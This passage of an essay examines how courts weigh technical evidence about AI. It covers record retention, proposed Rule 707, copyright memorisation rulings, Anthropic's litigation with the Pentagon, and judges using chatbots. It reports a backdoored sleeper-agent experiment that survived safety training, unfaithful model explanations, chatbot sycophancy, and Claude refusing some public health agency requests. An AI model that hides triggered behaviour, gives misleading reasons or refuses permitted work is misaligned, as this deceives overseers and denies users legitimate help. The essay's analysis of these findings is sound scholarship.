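Courts have the least experience with software whose developers can't state the rule it follows. In *State v. Chun*, a programmer could at least describe how a breath tester's software adjusted the fuel-cell reading. The developers of an AI hiring tool may have no comparable rule to describe, although researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model.

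A chatbot's explanation of its answer is poor evidence of how it reached that answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models a series of example questions whose answer was always option A. The models then tended to pick A on new questions and gave reasons that never mentioned the pattern.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer 3% of the time. An expert who asks the question 20 times has a 54% chance of never seeing that answer, and even after 100 attempts the chance is about 5%. So if an expert can't reproduce an answer, the judge should ask how many times the expert tried. Many scoring tools give the same output whenever they get the same input, so the judge should find out early which kind of system the case involves.

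When a model has changed since the events in dispute, records made at the time are the best evidence of what it did. On December 3, 2026, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did and what people told it to do (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The guidance creates no new duty to keep records, but a company may have to justify "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the AI provider doesn't store users' requests or the replies.

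Keeping every record would harm privacy. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would normally have deleted, and OpenAI objected on its users' behalf. A dispute over a single answer requires much less: the model version, its settings and hidden instructions, the request and the reply. An expert can use these to run the request a thousand times and count how often the answer comes up. In the hiring case, the judge should order the vendor at the start to preserve the version that scored the applicants.

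### A rule for evidence that AI produces

American courts have spent more than three years on the narrower problem of AI evidence offered without an expert. Suppose a patient sues a doctor for missing a tumour and offers the court an AI system's report on the scan. A radiologist who gave the same opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702, which the Supreme Court interpreted in *Daubert*. The patient might avoid that test by offering the report on its own.

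Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this loophole, as LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) explains. The report would have to help the judge or jury, rest on enough facts or data, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods to this patient.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has stalled. The federal committee on evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A year later the committee decided not to advance the rule and planned a small conference for fall 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated in May 2026 that any version was more than three years from taking effect. More recently,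 Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant because existing rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Others feared that it would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She also suggested limiting the rule to "computer-generated conclusions".

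Roth's answer is persuasive, but the rule would solve only part of the problem. It would apply a test that many judges find difficult, as Gatowski's survey showed. It also wouldn't give the other side anyone to cross-examine. And it would hardly affect the hiring case, where the parties disagree about what the tool did and neither offers its scores as expert opinion.

### Manuals, tutorials and specialised juries

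Many federal judges turn first to the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center introduced in 1994. The third edition came out in 2011, before most of the technology in current AI disputes existed. The fourth, published at the end of 2025, added chapters on computer science and AI. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, and Laurie Hobart, a law professor, wrote the AI chapter.

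A chapter like this gives a judge some vocabulary before either side's experts start teaching. But it can't describe the AI system at issue in a particular case, and it will go out of date. Neutral teaching material can also become a political target. In February 2026 the Center removed the manual's new chapter on climate science after Republican state attorneys general complained that it was biased.

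The Center also runs workshops and online courses, although the Northwestern survey suggests that many judges still get no AI training. Brookings recommends technology tutorials in individual cases, with both sides agreeing on the topics and presenters where possible. It suggests trying them in appeals courts too, where judges sometimes look up technical facts that nobody has checked. Brookings also proposes a referral service to give judges the names of independent AI specialists. This would help judges who, like some of those Cecil and Willging interviewed, struggle to find a suitable neutral expert.

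Kevin Frazier, a law professor, goes further in The Regulatory Review's *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation*, proposing that jurors with relevant knowledge decide complex AI cases. In 1980 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that a lawsuit can be so complex that an ordinary jury would deny the parties due process. The court considered the size of the case, the difficulty of its concepts and how hard it was to separate the issues. Frazier thinks AI cases will often be that complex. Specialized juries have old precedents, including a jury of cooks and fishmongers that tried a seller of bad food in 1394. A Delaware law of 1987 still lets judges order a special jury in a complex civil case.

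The 1980 ruling is a weak basis for putting experts on juries. Few courts have followed it, and its reasoning could equally support trial by a judge alone. Fishmongers also knew from experience how to recognize bad fish, whereas a software engineer may know little about a particular company's model. If an engineer on the jury explained the model wrongly to the other jurors, no lawyer would be in the room to object. A neutral expert who testifies in open court seems better, because both sides can hear the explanation and challenge it. The court could hold a tutorial first to settle the vocabulary and find out what the experts dispute.

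### Does a model contain copies of its training data?

A tutorial can still leave a judge with too simple a picture. AI models are popularly said to learn patterns and not store copies of their training data. In November 2025, two European trial courts reached opposite results within a week on whether models store such copies.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because its numbers did not store any of Getty's photographs. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests, so the court held that the model contained copies.

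Both courts may have been right about the facts. A model can memorise a lyric that appears many times in its training data and keep nothing recognisable of a photograph it processed once. But the law also mattered. An expert can show how much of a song a model reproduces, and how often, but a judge has to decide whether the model contains a copy when nobody can read the lyrics in its numbers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

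In 2026, two American courts had to consider how much control a developer keeps over a model after delivering it. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted the right to use them for anything lawful. When Anthropic refused, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one declaration in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit.

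The government's technical case rested largely on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" controlled by a hostile company.

Judge Rita Lin, who also has the Workday case, ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies partly on a sworn statement by an Anthropic executive, Thiyagu Ramasamy, which the government did not rebut:

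- Once Anthropic has delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, it can't alter the model or shut it down.
- Updating Claude means training a new model to replace the old one.
- Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone uses it in operations.
- Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude.

The government's argument changed during the case. On March 17, Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin held that the law in her case was aimed at covert sabotage and did not cover an open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the government had illegally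 punished Anthropic for criticising it.

Lin needed to understand the difference between a delivered model and its next version, and to notice when the government switched from arguing about one to arguing about the other. She did not need to know how to train a model. The journalist Roger Parloff reported that both sides had agreed to a decision on the written record, so she had no live expert testimony to help her.

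The Pentagon's tests may offer less protection than they seem to. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 could have missed it. Lin observed that the government's record contained no explanation of why testing would fail to find hidden biases. An expert could have supplied this experiment as an example. But it would have counted against every developer, and it is not evidence of whether Anthropic was likely to do such a thing.

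Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit upheld the other decision by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that Anthropic could influence Claude even without a hidden switch. He reasoned that the company shapes each new version by training it, and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems that stay "trapped in amber". The opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), also drew heavily on Michael's memo, which cited Anthropic's power to change the model's guardrails and weights, its refusal of the contract term, and an executive's questions about the use of Claude in an operation abroad.

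| | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What must they be able to do? | Sabotage a system or otherwise subvert it | "Manipulate" a product, even with good motives |
| How can Anthropic influence Claude? | Not after delivery, and the Pentagon tests each new version | By training each new version |
| Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic? | Largely to punish its public criticism | Because it refused a contract term |

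The majority was right that training shapes what a model will do. Lin's order describes a mild example from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from a public health agency. Nobody had acted maliciously, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. But any company that replaces Anthropic will also train its models. Anthropic stood out because it openly refused a contract term, and deciding whether such a company might later interfere with its product requires a judgment about people. The majority largely left that judgment to Hegseth.

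Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deliberate subversion and deceit, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling. As in many patent cases, much depended on what a word meant, a question an engineer could not have settled.

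The two courts disagreed less about technology than the results suggest. Katsas wrote that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law she was applying. The courts did disagree about the Pentagon's motives. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. The majority answered that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" instead of checking how each contractor used Claude.

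On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing.

### Should a court decide whether a model is too dangerous?

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would give judges a harder job. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would have to work out several things quickly:

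- What can the model do, and did the testers try hard enough to find out?
- How likely is it that someone will misuse the model, or that it will cause harm without being told to?
- How soon could that happen, and how many people could it hurt?
- How well do the developer's safeguards work?
- Would blocking this model help if similar ones are already available?

US courts normally grant an injunction before trial only if irreparable harm is *likely*, a requirement that the Supreme Court emphasised in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). Under this rule, the government could fail to stop an AI release even if the judge believed its expert. Suppose the expert puts the chance that the release will kill 100,000 people at 1%. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, which most people would consider a good reason to wait, but a 1% chance doesn't make the harm likely. Now suppose the developer's expert puts the chance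 at 0.001%, which reduces the expected toll to one death. Neither expert has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. Congress would therefore need to say how small a chance is enough, and who loses if the judge can't choose between the estimates.

Courts also have little time. A federal judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days, with one extension of the same length. By comparison, NASA's engineers had about ten months to study Toyota's throttle. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no court can recall every copy.

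Judge Robert Warren faced a similar problem in March 1979, when the US government asked him to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Scientists gave him conflicting statements about the danger. He blocked publication within days, fearing that wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war. He also suggested a panel of mediators, which the magazine rejected. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar information. Warren's caution is understandable, but his order could not keep the information secret.

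An expert agency could start much earlier, test a model for months, and set conditions short of a ban, whereas a judge may first hear of the model when the dispute is already urgent. Judges also know the limits of their technical expertise. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical dispute over air pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

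Agencies can be slow too. Caputo describes an air-quality rule that took three years and 700,000 public comments to change one number. Agencies have also lost some of their independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A president could now fire an AI regulator for refusing to block a company that had criticised the government. Lin concluded that the Pentagon's security reasons for excluding Anthropic appeared to be a pretext, which helps explain why a developer would prefer to face a judge. Anthropic also has an interest in making its products hard to block. A government that must wait until a danger is imminent may act too late.

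An agency should probably be able to halt a release on its own evidence for about two weeks, and then have to convince a judge. The judge could check whether the agency had tested the right version, shown the developer its results and explained how it got from the results to the risk. A judge with a working knowledge of AI could answer these questions in days. The developer should have to supply its own test results, because the government can't otherwise prove what only the developer knows. A judge would still need a neutral expert if the two sides disagreed about the tests, so the court should have a list of vetted specialists before the first case.

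### Can a judge use an AI system as a tutor?

Caputo thinks AI could let judges query large technical records far more cheaply and find the assumptions on which a conclusion depends. Such help would have been useful to a judge with thousands of entries from Horizon's error log. But a chatbot that explains technology to a judge in private is doing a technical advisor's job, so Judge Tashima's safeguards are a good test of whether judges should use one this way.

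A judge who consults a chatbot in a dispute about AI can't assume it is neutral. In Anthropic's case, the judge should not ask Claude or a competitor's chatbot how Anthropic trains its models. In the hiring case, the judge would still need to check whether the vendor had built its tool on a model from the chatbot's maker. A chatbot may also lean towards whatever answer the question suggests, so a judge who already favours one expert could easily get an answer that supports that expert.

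The chatbot should explain terms, find passages in the record and suggest questions for the experts, but it shouldn't say which expert is right. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who questioned a single AI adviser became much more confident but no more accurate.

The ban on outside facts is the hardest safeguard to apply, because a chatbot may draw on its training data even when the judge tells it to use only the documents in the case. The American Bar Association's model code of conduct bars judges from investigating facts independently, including online. A general explanation of how statisticians adjust for experience is probably acceptable, but a claim about how this vendor's tool does it has to come from the evidence.

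*Disclosure* is easier with an AI than with a human advisor, because the judge can save the entire conversation. Judge Kevin Newsom showed how in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robbery case that depended on whether the victim had been "physically restrained". He asked three chatbots what the phrase means, ten times each, and published their slightly varying answers with his opinion. Publishing the answers was a good precaution, but the lawyers had no chance to respond to them before the decision.

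Official guidance is looser than Tashima's safeguards. In interim guidance from July 2025, the administrative office of the US federal courts allowed judges to experiment with AI but warned them not to delegate decisions to it. It also said users should check AI's output and consider whether to disclose its use. That month, two federal judges withdrew error-filled orders and later said members of their staff had used AI to draft them. English guidance from October 2025 makes judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name, but doesn't generally require them to describe their research. Misuse of AI was still among the main topics when leaders of the US judiciary met in September 2026, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

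A judge who wants a chatbot as a tutor could follow Judge Whyte's practice with human experts and give both sides the full conversation before the hearing. If the chatbot had misdescribed how the hiring tool weighs recent experience, a statistician for the vendor or the applicants would probably notice and could correct the error before the judge relied on it.
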